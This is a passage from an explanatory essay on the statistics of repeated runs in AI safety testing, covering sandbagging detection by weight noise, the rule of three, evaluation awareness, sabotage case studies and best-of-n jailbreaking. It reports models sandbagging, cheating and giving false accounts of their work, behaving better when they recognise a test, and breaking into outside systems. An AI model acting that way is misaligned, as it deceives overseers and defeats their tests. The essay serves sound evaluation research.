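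Randomness also prevents a second laboratory from reproducing a particular output, but the laboratory can still check whether it gets a similar failure rate. If one laboratory finds 7 failures in 200 runs and another finds 4 in 200, the results are compatible, since a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

Testers also have to watch the settings that remain. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that this model always reasons before it answers, and that an "effort" setting controls how much. The default is medium, but it was high on the previous model, Opus 5. A tester who compares the two models at their default settings would therefore also be comparing different amounts of reasoning.

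A tester can easily get round the restriction for the judge by running an open-weight model on their own machines. Where a provider still accepts a temperature setting, the tester can check that it has an effect by sending the same prompt repeatedly at temperature 0. If it does, the answers should agree for long stretches.

### Turning the temperature up

An evaluator looking for failures might want more randomness. At temperature 2, the coding agent from the original three-word example would delete the test about once in 8 runs instead of once in 28.

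A deletion at temperature 2 shows that the agent can delete the test, but if people use the agent at temperature 1, an evaluator still has to measure how often it does so at that setting. No fixed factor converts one rate into the other, because the effect of temperature depends on the scores of all the tokens at every step.

A higher temperature doesn't always produce more failures, either. Larsen found that Llama 3.1 8B complied with harmful requests least often (3.0% of the time) at temperature 1.0, even though its behaviour was also least consistent at that setting. Larsen suggests that answers at higher temperatures may have been less coherent and so failed to engage with the harmful request.

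Longer outputs make this problem worse. Suppose a higher temperature raises the chance of a nonsensical token from 0.01% to 1% per step. The chance of writing 500 tokens without one would then fall from 95% to 0.7%. A high temperature may therefore help to find failures that depend on a word or two, but it is a poor way to look for misbehaviour that requires a long series of competent actions.

### Adding noise to the weights

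Researchers have also tried to detect sandbagging by adding randomness to the model itself. A model is sandbagging if it deliberately underperforms on a test, which hides what it can do and could lead a developer to release it with too few safeguards. Repeating the test helps little if the model holds back every time.

*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice, Kreer and colleagues, 2024) proposed adding small random numbers to the model's weights, the learned values it uses to compute its token scores. Training has already adjusted an honest model's weights to perform well, so changing them all at random is very unlikely to improve its performance much. A sandbagging model has the ability to answer correctly, but something stops it from doing so. Noise that is too weak to destroy the ability may still disrupt whatever is holding it back, which would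 raise the model's score.

The researchers tested each model with no noise and then at a hundred increasing noise levels, and repeated this with five sets of random numbers. They calculated an improvement ratio,

$$\phi = \frac{m}{b}$$

where $b$ is the model's accuracy without noise and $m$ is its best accuracy with noise. Since $m$ is the best of hundreds of results, even an honest model will often score slightly above 1 by luck.

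Models doing their best had ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, while sandbagging models had ratios between 1.18 and 10.3. Most of the sandbagging models were following an instruction to answer badly, and two were password-locked, meaning they had been trained to perform poorly unless the prompt contained a password. In one further scenario, Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, was instead told to do its best on a set of mathematics problems, but its files included a note warning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. It got 66.6% of 30 problems right. Two noisy versions got all of them right, and their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note.

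Some of the larger ratios may overstate how much ability the noise recovered. A ratio of 10.3 is possible only if the model started below 10%, and random guessing on four-option questions scores 25%. Noise that made such a model guess at random would have multiplied its score by at least 2.5 without recovering any ability. Guessing can't explain the gains on the mathematics problems, which weren't multiple choice.

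A later test on harder cases was much less encouraging. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), led from the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and another team had to work out which two. The first team had trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate the answers of an 8-billion-parameter one unless a trigger was present. In one case the trigger was the number of spaces used to indent a list of tools. The second team classified only one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could train the models itself.

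Neither attempt used weight noise. The researchers tried it afterwards, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.038 on tasks where it wasn't. The difference was statistically significant but smaller than the spread within either group (0.116 and 0.076), so an evaluator could learn very little from a single ratio of, say, 1.08. When the researchers had merely instructed models to sandbag, the typical ratio was about 2, much closer to the 2024 results.

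Imitation may be harder to disrupt than an instruction because it has no separate step for noise to break. That can't be the whole explanation, since the two password-locked models in the 2024 study had ratios of 3.1 and 5.0. The difficulty of the tasks may also have mattered. Tice and colleagues had warned that noise might work less well on harder tests, where it could damage the ability itself, and the institute's tests included graduate-level science questions and hacking exercises.

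The method also requires many runs, which are expensive for long agent tasks. It needs access to the weights too, which customers of a commercial model don't have. Taylor and colleagues had more success with training. A single correct demonstration of a task restored the full performance of both sandbagging models on that task, but it sometimes improved the honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. They recommend that, for now, developers use such training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it.

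## What do many clean runs prove?

A test with no failures can support an upper limit on a model's failure probability, but it can't show that the probability is zero. A model that misbehaves on average once in a thousand runs has about a three in four chance of getting through 300 runs without a failure. How low the limit can be set depends on more than the number of runs.

### From clean runs to an upper limit

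The reasoning that gave the odds for three runs works for any number. If each run fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $n$ runs are all clean with probability $(1-p)^n$, and

$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1-(1-p)^n$$

An evaluator with a clean test can use the formula in reverse and ask which values of $p$ would have made a clean result surprising. By the usual convention, a result is surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives

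$$n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.00$$

For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is approximately $-p$, so $p \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three: if $n$ independent runs produce no failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about $3/n$.

| Clean runs | 95% upper limit | Failures a day this allows, at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
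| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% (one in a million) | 1 |

Even the last row allows an average of one failure a day. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure on any given day is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{10^6} \approx 1-e^{-1}$, or 63%.

At the prices Broadwater reports for small models, three million runs of a short prompt would cost about $250, including the judge, but three million runs of a ten-minute agent task would take 57 years of machine time. Rabanser and colleagues cite an aviation standard of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take three billion clean hours, too many for anyone to establish such a low rate by counting clean runs alone.

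Clean runs give an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it. After 300 clean runs, the limit is 1% whether the model never fails or fails once in a thousand runs. An evaluator who needs a best guess has to add an assumption. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, forecasts how often a model will misbehave once it is in use. It adds half a failure to the count of failures and one run to the total, so 300 clean runs give an estimate of 0.17%, about a sixth of the upper limit.

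The 95% confidence level also depends on which tests the developer reports. A model that fails exactly 1% of the time will complete 300 runs without a failure about one time in 20. A developer who tests 20 versions of a model, all of which fail at that rate, has about a 64% chance of getting at least one clean test. If the developer publishes only that test, readers can't be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

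### Repeated prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but repeated runs of the same prompt aren't independent. An evaluator can get 300 runs by running each of 30 prompts ten times, but a model that behaved well on a prompt the first nine times will probably behave well the tenth time, so the tenth run adds little.

The correlation between two runs on the same prompt, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts and not between runs. With $N$ prompts and $k$ runs of each, the effective sample size, meaning the number of fully independent runs that would be equally informative, is

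$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{Nk}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

For 30 prompts, ten runs and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to $300/5.5$, or about 55. The upper limit is then $3/55$, about 5.5%, compared with 1% if all 300 runs are treated as independent. A correlation of 0.5 isn't unusually pessimistic. The correlation is 0.47 in the earlier example, where a model fails half the time on 10 prompts out of 100 and never on the rest.

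| Test, with a correlation of 0.5 | Runs | Effective sample size | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 prompts, 10 runs each | 300 | 55 | 5.5% |
| 30 prompts, 100 runs each | 3,000 | 59 | 5.1% |
| 100 prompts, 10 runs each | 1,000 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 300 prompts, 1 run each | 300 | 300 | 1% |

Ten times as many runs on the same 30 prompts barely lower the limit, and no number of them would bring it below 5%.

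A clean test can't be used to estimate the correlation between runs of the same prompt, because every prompt has zero failures and the scores don't vary. The evaluator has to either use a value from another test on which the model did fail, or assume the worst case, a correlation of 1, and count prompts instead of runs. Under that assumption, the 30-prompt test gives an upper limit of about 10% on the failure rate.

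As with the standard error, an evaluator who cares only about these 30 prompts can count all 300 runs and keep the 1% limit. But that limit applies only to the average failure rate across the prompts. Each prompt has just ten clean runs, which are compatible with a failure probability as high as 26% for that prompt.

### Failures that nobody notices

A clean run is one in which the judge found nothing wrong. If the judge catches only 60% of failures, 300 clean runs give as much evidence as 180 checked by a judge that catches every failure, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 1.7%.

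Williams and colleagues wanted to be able to claim that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new kind of misalignment into ChatGPT above a certain rate. They had a sample of about 700,000 responses from real use, for which the rule of three would have given a limit of one in 233,000. But that limit holds only if an auditor would notice a single case, which is hard when nobody has described that kind of misbehaviour before. They assumed instead that their audit would catch any new kind that appeared at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and wanted no more than a 5% chance of missing any of them. To be caught that reliably, a kind of misbehaviour has to be common enough to appear about 20 times on average in the sample, compared with three under the rule of three. This gave a threshold of 0.00286%, or one in 35,000, and their audit found no new kind of misalignment above it.

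That number is less misleading than one from the rule of three, but it still assumes that the audit always detects a misalignment once there are ten cases of it. The evidence for that assumption is thin. In a retrospective check, the audit would have caught the one novel misalignment the team knew of, which had appeared with GPT-5.1, but that behaviour was fairly common.

Human reviewers can also wrongly dismiss a failure that the judge caught. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes running Anthropic's Fable 5.2 through a set of tests that tempt models to cheat. The model hardly ever cheated on most of them. Where the judge did report cheating, peralice skimmed the transcripts and at first suspected that the judge was faulty, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. On a closer look, peralice found that the account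 was false. It gave slightly different numbers from those in the model's code, and the difference mattered.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Extra runs reduce uncertainty about how a model behaves under test conditions, but they don't show whether it behaves the same way in real use. For example, a model may recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result.

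Suppose a coding agent deletes failing tests in 2% of runs when it believes the work is real, but never when it recognises an evaluation, and it recognises 95% of evaluations. Its failure rate under test is then 5% of 2%, or 0.1%. An evaluator who does 300 runs will most likely see no deletions and report an upper limit of 1%, half the true rate in use. With ten thousand runs, the evaluator would typically put the rate between 0.05% and 0.18%, and with a million, between 0.094% and 0.106%. More runs narrow the range, but the estimate remains 20 times too low. Under real conditions, 300 runs would have shown at least one deletion more than 99% of the time.

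Models can recognise many tests. Williams and colleagues gave transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. The copies labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. They often relied on obvious cues in the format, such as exam-style questions.

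A model that can spot a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. To see whether models do, the researchers searched the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. GPT-5.2 wrote that it was undergoing an alignment test in 26.8% of runs on a set of tests for scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own), and in 0.018% of real conversations. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the share of alignment-test runs in which OpenAI's o3 wrote that it was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6% over a stretch of training meant only to improve its abilities, although that training included no alignment tests.

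It is much less clear whether recognizing a test makes a model behave better. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on long agent tasks in which the model runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations, so a clean test of one of these models would, if anything, understate how safely it behaves in real situations. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them the purpose of the evaluation did. The correct purpose moved their scores substantially in one direction, and a wrong one moved them in the other. The gaps were largest in the models that most often stated a mistaken idea of what the test was about.

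peralice's result points in the opposite direction. On one task that invites cheating, Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, the figure dropped to 7%. The same line hardly affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and it covers one added line in one artificial setting. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line mentions behaviour and so gives the model a strong hint about the objective. They also concern different companies' models. Still, an evaluator can't assume that the gap between testing and use always runs the same way.

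Developers do not always publish enough to show how evaluation awareness affects a given model's behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) makes this complaint about Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used a judge and tools that read the model's internal activity to score audit transcripts for evaluation awareness. In 43% of them, the score was high enough to mean that the awareness had influenced a concrete choice. According to cheema, the company gives little or no indication of how large the influence was or whether it made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, readers cannot correct a failure rate for evaluation awareness.

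Discarding the runs in which the model mentions being tested is not a safe fix either. On a task that tempts the model to falsify a log, Schoen and Nitishinskaya found that o3's misbehaviour fell from 95.2% late in capability training to 0.7% in the released version, while the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders and oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to leave this reasoning out of the text. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell which, and rerunning the task would produce the same low rates in both cases.

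OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) discusses evaluation awareness as part of the question of whether results from fixed tests carry over to real use. The company also monitors models during training and deployment, commissions adversarial audits, and uses the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues describe. They cut off real conversations with an older model after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 transcripts made this way looked like evaluations 5.1% of the time, almost the same rate as real transcripts.

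Removing the cues did not remove every difference between the simulation and real use. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 were reasonably close for most kinds of misbehaviour. The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. Chance can't explain that gap, since even 100,000 replies at the real rate would contain about 35 cases. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to technical differences between the simulated and real environments. A larger sample from the same simulation would have produced a more precise estimate of the same wrong rate.

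### A null result on sabotage

The UK AI Security Institute ran a serious test for sabotage in early 2026 and found none. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company and got a task that involved monitoring or changing the behaviour of an AI model, sometimes itself. It could sabotage the task by quietly doing it badly.

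A second model, also Sonnet 4.5, ran the simulation. It wrote the user's messages, made up the results of commands, and could rewind the conversation to try another approach. The institute varied the aim of the research, the method, whether the assistant was working on its own replacement, and whether it worked alone or with a user. It picked some aims, such as making a model less inclined to preserve itself, because earlier versions of the Claude models had reacted unusually to them. In most scenarios, the simulator also had explicit instructions to look for sabotage.

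A judge flagged a small share of the runs. Human reviewers concluded that the flagged runs they read were false alarms, mostly cases where the model had a reasonable justification for doing less than the ideal. The institute did not confirm any sabotage by the four models.

To check realism, Souly and colleagues collected logs of their own staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and had the simulator recreate the same tasks. They then showed Claude models one real and one simulated transcript and asked which was the test. Most did worse than chance and the best was right 62% of the time, so the simulated environment was convincing. The sabotage scenarios were less convincing, since the models could tell them apart from ordinary work, often because the stakes were so high. The researchers consider this partly unavoidable, because a model that has never been given such a sensitive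 task may reasonably suspect a test. Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test unprompted in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%.

The case study reports rates without a total number of runs, so its null result can't be converted into a numerical limit. If there had been 1,000 independent runs of a model, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.3%. The real limit would be higher because the effective sample size is smaller when conversations branch off from the same starting point and share much of their text, or when scenarios are built from the same few components. Refusals also raise the limit. Sonnet 4.5 and the new Opus often declined to help with the research at all, and a model that openly declines a task has had no chance to sabotage it in secret. If half of the 1,000 runs had ended in refusals, the limit would double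 to 0.6%.

We also don't know how many cases of sabotage the judge would have missed, because the researchers had no confirmed case to tune it on. But the simulator pushed the models toward sabotage, so a clean result is more impressive than the same number of clean runs on ordinary tasks. The findings are decent evidence that these models don't readily sabotage this sort of research when given a motive and an opportunity, but they don't rule out sabotage at a rate of, say, one in 10,000.

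### A few failures among many runs

When a test finds only a few failures, dividing failures by runs gives a rough estimate of the model's failure rate. In 2026, Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That is about one incident per 47,000 runs, but allowing for chance alone, the 95% interval is roughly one in 228,000 to one in 16,000.

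The larger problem is the denominator of 141,000 runs. A model can break into an outside system only if it has a connection to one, and these models had one because of a configuration error. If, for illustration, the error affected 3,000 of the runs, the rate among runs where an incident was possible would be one in 1,000. Dividing by all 141,000 mixes the model's behaviour with the frequency of the error. The tests also asked the models to hack, so neither rate measures how often a model would attack an outside system during an ordinary task such as editing a spreadsheet. If one faulty setup allowed more than one of the incidents, they would not be three independent events.

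### A model that picks its moment

So far, we have assumed that the model has a fixed chance of failing in a given situation. A model that chooses when to misbehave breaks this assumption. If a model behaves well whenever it suspects that it is being watched, and it always recognises a test, it will pass 300 runs or three million, just as a well-behaved model would. Since both models are certain to pass, the result gives no reason to believe that we have one rather than the other. The runs no longer count as separate pieces of evidence, because a single policy decides all of them, so the effective sample size is one.

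*Frontier Models Can Take Actions at Low Probabilities* (March 2026) found that frontier models can take an action very rarely when told to. Souly and colleagues accept that their test could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is highly confident it won't be caught.

Repeated runs are still informative if the model sometimes fails to recognise that it is being tested. If it fails to recognise a share $m$ of tests, about $mn$ of $n$ clean runs reflect its behaviour in real use, and the upper limit becomes $3/(mn)$. With 5% unrecognised, as in the invented example, 300 clean runs count as 15 and support a limit of about 20%. But $m$ may be tiny. The copies of GPT-5.2 that Williams and colleagues questioned labelled 99.99% of the scheming tests as evaluations. If a model recognised tests that reliably and acted on it, only one run in 10,000 would be informative, so three million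 clean runs would count as 300. In that case, making the test harder to recognise lowers the limit far more efficiently than running it again.

### Would a deterministic model be easier to certify?

If randomness makes it so hard to rule out misbehavior, a developer might prefer to certify a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. One run, rather than three million, would then be enough to show what the model does on that prompt.

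Determinism is an advantage when the list of inputs is short and closed. Suppose a company uses a model only to answer 5,000 fixed questions, worded identically each time. If the model is deterministic, 5,000 runs cover everything it will ever do. If its outputs are sampled, it would take 15 billion runs to bring the upper limit on the failure rate for each question down to one in a million.

Most models have no such list. Hydari and Iqbal's figure of about $10^{94}$ possible texts of twenty tokens applies to prompts as well as to answers, so an evaluator has to test a sample of prompts and generalise. Suppose the evaluator draws $n$ prompts at random from real use and runs each one once. Let $\bar p$ be the average failure probability over all the prompts in use. For a deterministic model, every single prompt has a failure probability of 0 or 1, and $\bar p$ is simply the share of prompts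 that fail. In both cases, the chance that all $n$ runs are clean is

$$(1-\bar p)^n$$

This is the formula from the start of the section, so it gives the same limit of $3/n$. Three hundred clean runs on 300 random prompts give a limit of 1% whether or not the model is deterministic. Determinism removes uncertainty only about the prompts the evaluator has already tried.

If a deterministic model fails on a prompt, it will fail on that prompt every time, which helps an attacker as much as a developer. A clean result is permanent too, but it covers only that exact prompt. An agent's prompt usually includes file names, command outputs and perhaps the date, so the prompt that passed the test may never come up again. An innocent rewording can change a sampled model's failure probability by several orders of magnitude, so an evaluator has little reason to assume that a deterministic model would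 treat near-identical prompts alike.

A certificate for a sampled model therefore can't be a guarantee. It can state, with 95% confidence, that this copy of the model at these settings fails in fewer than 1% of runs when the prompts come from a named source and a named judge scores the outputs. Changing any of those terms requires a new test. The prompts change even when the model doesn't, because people start using it for other things. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical kind of misbehaviour, the rate varied more during a single model's time in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the developer's standing instructions may account for some of that. The issuer would have to keep renewing the certificate with fresh prompts, and a renewal based on 300 clean runs would still allow one failure in every hundred.

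## What does asking the same question thousands of times uncover?

Thousands of runs can turn up harmful answers to requests that a model almost always refuses. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details, 10,000 times each to five small open-weight models with safety training. They used temperature 1, never changed the wording, and added no jailbreak (a prompt engineered to get around a model's safety training). For comparison, they collected one greedy answer to each request.

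| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Olmo, the safest of the five models, gave a harmful answer to just one request under greedy decoding, but to 56 when its answers were sampled. For each of the other 257 requests, 10,000 runs without a harmful answer put a 95% upper limit of 0.03% on the probability of one, by the rule of three.

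The safety ranking of two models depended on the number of runs. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 runs per request it had given harmful answers to more. This can happen when two models spread their failures differently. Suppose model A always fails on 2% of requests and never on the rest, while model B fails 0.1% of the time on every request. With one run per request, A looks twenty times worse. After 1,000 runs per request, A has still failed on only 2% of requests, but B has failed at least once on about 63%.

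Which of these two is safer depends on how people use them. If everyone asks once, A gives twenty times as many harmful answers as B. But someone who wants a harmful answer to one particular request, and can keep asking, will usually have a better chance of getting one from B.

### False alarms add up too

The judge in this experiment scored answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful. One answer that scored 0.75 warned that making a fake passport is illegal, then offered some general steps "for educational purposes". A developer would probably count that as a failure, but a model could write something more harmful.

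Even a very accurate judge causes problems at this scale. If it wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000, then after 10,000 runs of each request it will have flagged at least one answer on about 63% of requests, even if the model refused every time. The Olmo result suggests that this judge did better than that, because a false alarm rate above about one in 50,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have pushed Olmo's figure past 17.9%. The judge may have made more mistakes on the other models' answers, though.

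Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the choice of judge can matter. They sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B, an old open-weight model from Meta. With one answer per request, all three of their judging methods found no failures. They then sent each request 100 times, unchanged. Keyword matching, which counts any answer without a stock refusal phrase as harmful, now found at least one failure for every request. A trained classifier found one for 80% of requests, and a language model with detailed scoring instructions for 50%. After reading the answers, the researchers put the figure at about 42%, which they call an informal estimate. Some of the answers judged harmful were incoherent text containing words from the request.

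So more than half of the keyword matches were probably false alarms. But a rise from 0% to about 42% is still large, and it occurred at the default temperature of a popular program for running models at home.

### An attacker needs only one success

If a model fails with probability $p$ on each run, an evaluator who runs it $n$ times has a $1-(1-p)^n$ chance of seeing at least one failure, and an attacker has the same chance of getting one. When $p$ is 1%, an attacker who tries 90 times succeeds about 60% of the time. Researchers call this a best-of-n attack because the attacker keeps the best of $n$ results.

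*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading models of the time on 159 harmful requests, with up to 10,000 tries at each. A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet got a harmful answer 0.6% of the time, but 100 tries produced at least one harmful answer for 41% of the requests, and 10,000 tries did so for 78%. For GPT-4o, the figure after 10,000 tries was 89%. The researchers read every answer that their judge had flagged, which removes most of the worry about false alarms.

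Each of those tries also altered the prompt at random rather than repeating it exactly. With 500 tries, the altered prompts succeeded on 68% of the requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 56% for GPT-4o, whereas repeating the original wording at temperature 1 succeeded on only about 19% and 2.5%. At temperature 0, repeating the original barely helped. An evaluator who re-runs only the original wording will therefore underestimate what a persistent attacker can achieve.

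The prompts that worked were also unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues re-ran one, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time. A second laboratory that ran the prompt once would usually fail to reproduce the finding. With ten runs, and a 20% chance on each, it would have an 89% chance of reproducing it at least once.

### Why some requests hold out

In these experiments, the share of requests still unbroken usually fell slowly as the number of tries grew. Once most requests had broken, that share followed a rough power law: each tenfold increase in tries cut it by about the same factor. This is surprising because a request that breaks with probability $p$ on each try survives $n$ tries with probability $(1-p)^n$, which falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that individual requests follow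 this exponential pattern and found that the average falls more slowly because requests differ from one another.

A standard way to describe such differences is the Beta distribution, which has two parameters, $a$ and $b$. It gives a failure probability $p$ the density

$$f(p) = \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}$$

where $B(a,b)$ is a constant that makes the total equal 1. The average failure probability is $a/(a+b)$. The parameter $a$ controls how many requests have a failure probability close to zero, and a smaller $a$ puts more of them there.

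To get the expected unbroken share $U(n)$, average the survival chance $(1-p)^n$ over all requests:

$$U(n) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^n f(p)\,dp = \frac{B(a,\,b+n)}{B(a,b)} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(b+n)}{\Gamma(a+b+n)}$$

The integral is easy because the factor $(1-p)^n$ only raises the exponent of $(1-p)$ that is already there, from $b-1$ to $b+n-1$. The last step writes $B$ in terms of the gamma function $\Gamma$, which extends factorials to fractions. When $n$ is large, $\Gamma(b+n)/\Gamma(a+b+n)$ is close to $n^{-a}$, so

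$$U(n) \approx \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\,n^{-a}$$

With $a=0.5$ and $b=50$, the average failure probability is about 1%. We can compare this case with a model that fails exactly 1% of the time on every request.

| Runs per request | Broken, failure probabilities spread as Beta(0.5, 50) | Broken, every request at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 8.8% | 9.6% |
| 100 | 42.4% | 63.4% |
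| 1,000 | 78.2% | 99.996% |
| 10,000 | 93.0% | effectively 100% |

With one run per request, the two models look the same. After 1,000 runs, the second model, which has a 1% chance of failing on every request, has almost no unbroken requests left, while the first still has more than a fifth. The first model's failure probability varies by request, so the easy requests break early and the hard ones remain. About 8% of its requests have a failure probability below one in 10,000, and these make up most of the 7% that survive 10,000 runs. To halve that 7%, an attacker needs about 40,000 tries per request in total, whereas 69 more tries are always enough to halve the second model's unbroken share.

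Schaeffer and colleagues prove that the power law appears if, and under mild conditions only if, the density of failure probabilities near zero behaves like a power of $p$, so the distribution doesn't have to be exactly Beta. This also explains an exception in Hughes and colleagues' data. The share of unbroken requests for Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law because every request broke within the allowed number of tries and there was no group of very hard requests to slow the decline.

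### Forecasting from a hundred tries

If the share of prompts still unbroken after repeated tries follows a predictable curve, an evaluator can measure the start of the curve and calculate the rest. Hughes and colleagues fitted a power law to the first 1,000 tries and forecast the result after up to 10,000 tries, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, need fewer tries. Their method, SABER, runs each request $n$ times, counts the failures, and finds the values of $a$ and $b$ that make those counts most likely. It then starts from the unbroken share after $n$ tries and extends it to a larger number $N$:

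$$\hat U(N) = U(n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\hat a}$$

SABER used 100 tries per request to predict the share of requests on which an attack would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries. Its average error was 1.66 percentage points across twelve combinations of attack, model and judge. The researchers measured the true values by running each request 10,000 times.

A simpler method had an error of 12.04 points. It uses each request's observed failure rate as its failure probability, so it predicts that a request with no failures in 100 tries will never fail. In the Beta(0.5, 50) example, 58% of requests have no failures after 100 tries. The simpler method would therefore predict that 42% are broken after 1,000 tries, when the true figure is 78%. With the correct value of $a$, SABER's formula gives 82%. The remaining error arises because $b$ is large compared with $n$. Feng and colleagues provide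 a correction for this, which adds $b+(a-1)/2$ to both $n$ and $N$ and brings the forecast to 78%.

In their simulations, with 10,000 runs in total and no limit on the number of requests, the estimate of $a$ was most precise at about ten runs on each of 1,000 requests. Even for predicting what thousands of repeats would show, testing more requests can be better than repeating the same ones.

SABER's forecasts assume that failure probabilities, including those of requests that have not failed yet, follow a Beta distribution. This distribution fitted the data acceptably in nine of the twelve combinations. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues instead that the logarithms of these probabilities roughly follow a bell curve. Fewer requests would then have extremely small failure probabilities, so the share of unbroken requests would fall faster and faster relative to a fixed power law.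 If Biroli is right, a forecast that holds the exponent fixed will underestimate the risk at large $n$. When SABER was wrong, it also tended to underestimate the risk.

Some requests may also be unbreakable, for example because a filter blocks them every time. Feng and colleagues can include a share of such requests in their model, and the percentage of requests broken then levels off below 100%. But 100 clean runs don't show that a request is unbreakable, because it could still break in a later run. An evaluator who wants to know where the curve levels off therefore has to make an assumption about runs nobody has sampled.

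### What a one-in-10,000 failure shows

Researchers disagree about how much can be inferred about a model from a very rare failure. According to *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026), what matters for safety is whether harmful content "can appear at all". On this view, one harmful answer in 10,000 runs shows what the model can be brought to do, even if it refuses in the other 9,999. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that safety training may make harmful answers less likely without ruling them out, although they leave open whether some of the extra failures found by repeating the question are an artefact of sampling.

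The objection to this is that a model that samples from its full distribution has some chance of writing any text that fits within its length limit, including a bomb recipe or the whole of *Hamlet*. This is because the formula that turns scores into probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If a model is unsafe whenever a harmful answer is possible, then every such model is unsafe, so only the rate of harmful answers can distinguish a good model from a bad one.

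This is correct about what is possible, but a failure that turns up in 10,000 runs is much more than merely possible. If each token of a particular 100-token text has a probability of 10%, the whole text has a probability of $10^{-100}$, and no feasible amount of sampling would find it. One failure in 10,000 runs gives an estimate of the failure rate, though a very uncertain one, with a 95% interval from roughly one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

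The length of a rare answer also affects how strong it is as evidence. If a model wrongly answers "yes" once in 10,000 runs, that may be close to a random slip. A coherent page of correct instructions is very unlikely to come about that way, so even one example is good evidence that the model has the knowledge to write it. But the model's disposition to write such a page could still be very weak.

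The decoder can also affect whether a harmful answer is possible. Many programs discard unlikely tokens before they sample. In Nguyen and colleagues' experiment, the decoder kept only the 40 most likely tokens at each step, and of those only the top ones that together made up 90% of the probability. In the three-word example at temperature 1, the 90% rule would keep "fix" and "ask", which together have 96.4% of the probability, and discard "delete". The coding agent would then never delete the test at this step, although the model itself had not changed.

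How much a rare failure matters also depends on who repeats the request. An attacker who can recognise a good answer may be able to use a success rate of one in 10,000, unless the provider notices the failed attempts. For someone who asks once, the same probability is negligible. A failure such as an agent wiping a company's records can occur without anyone deliberately repeating a request, because ordinary use involves many runs.

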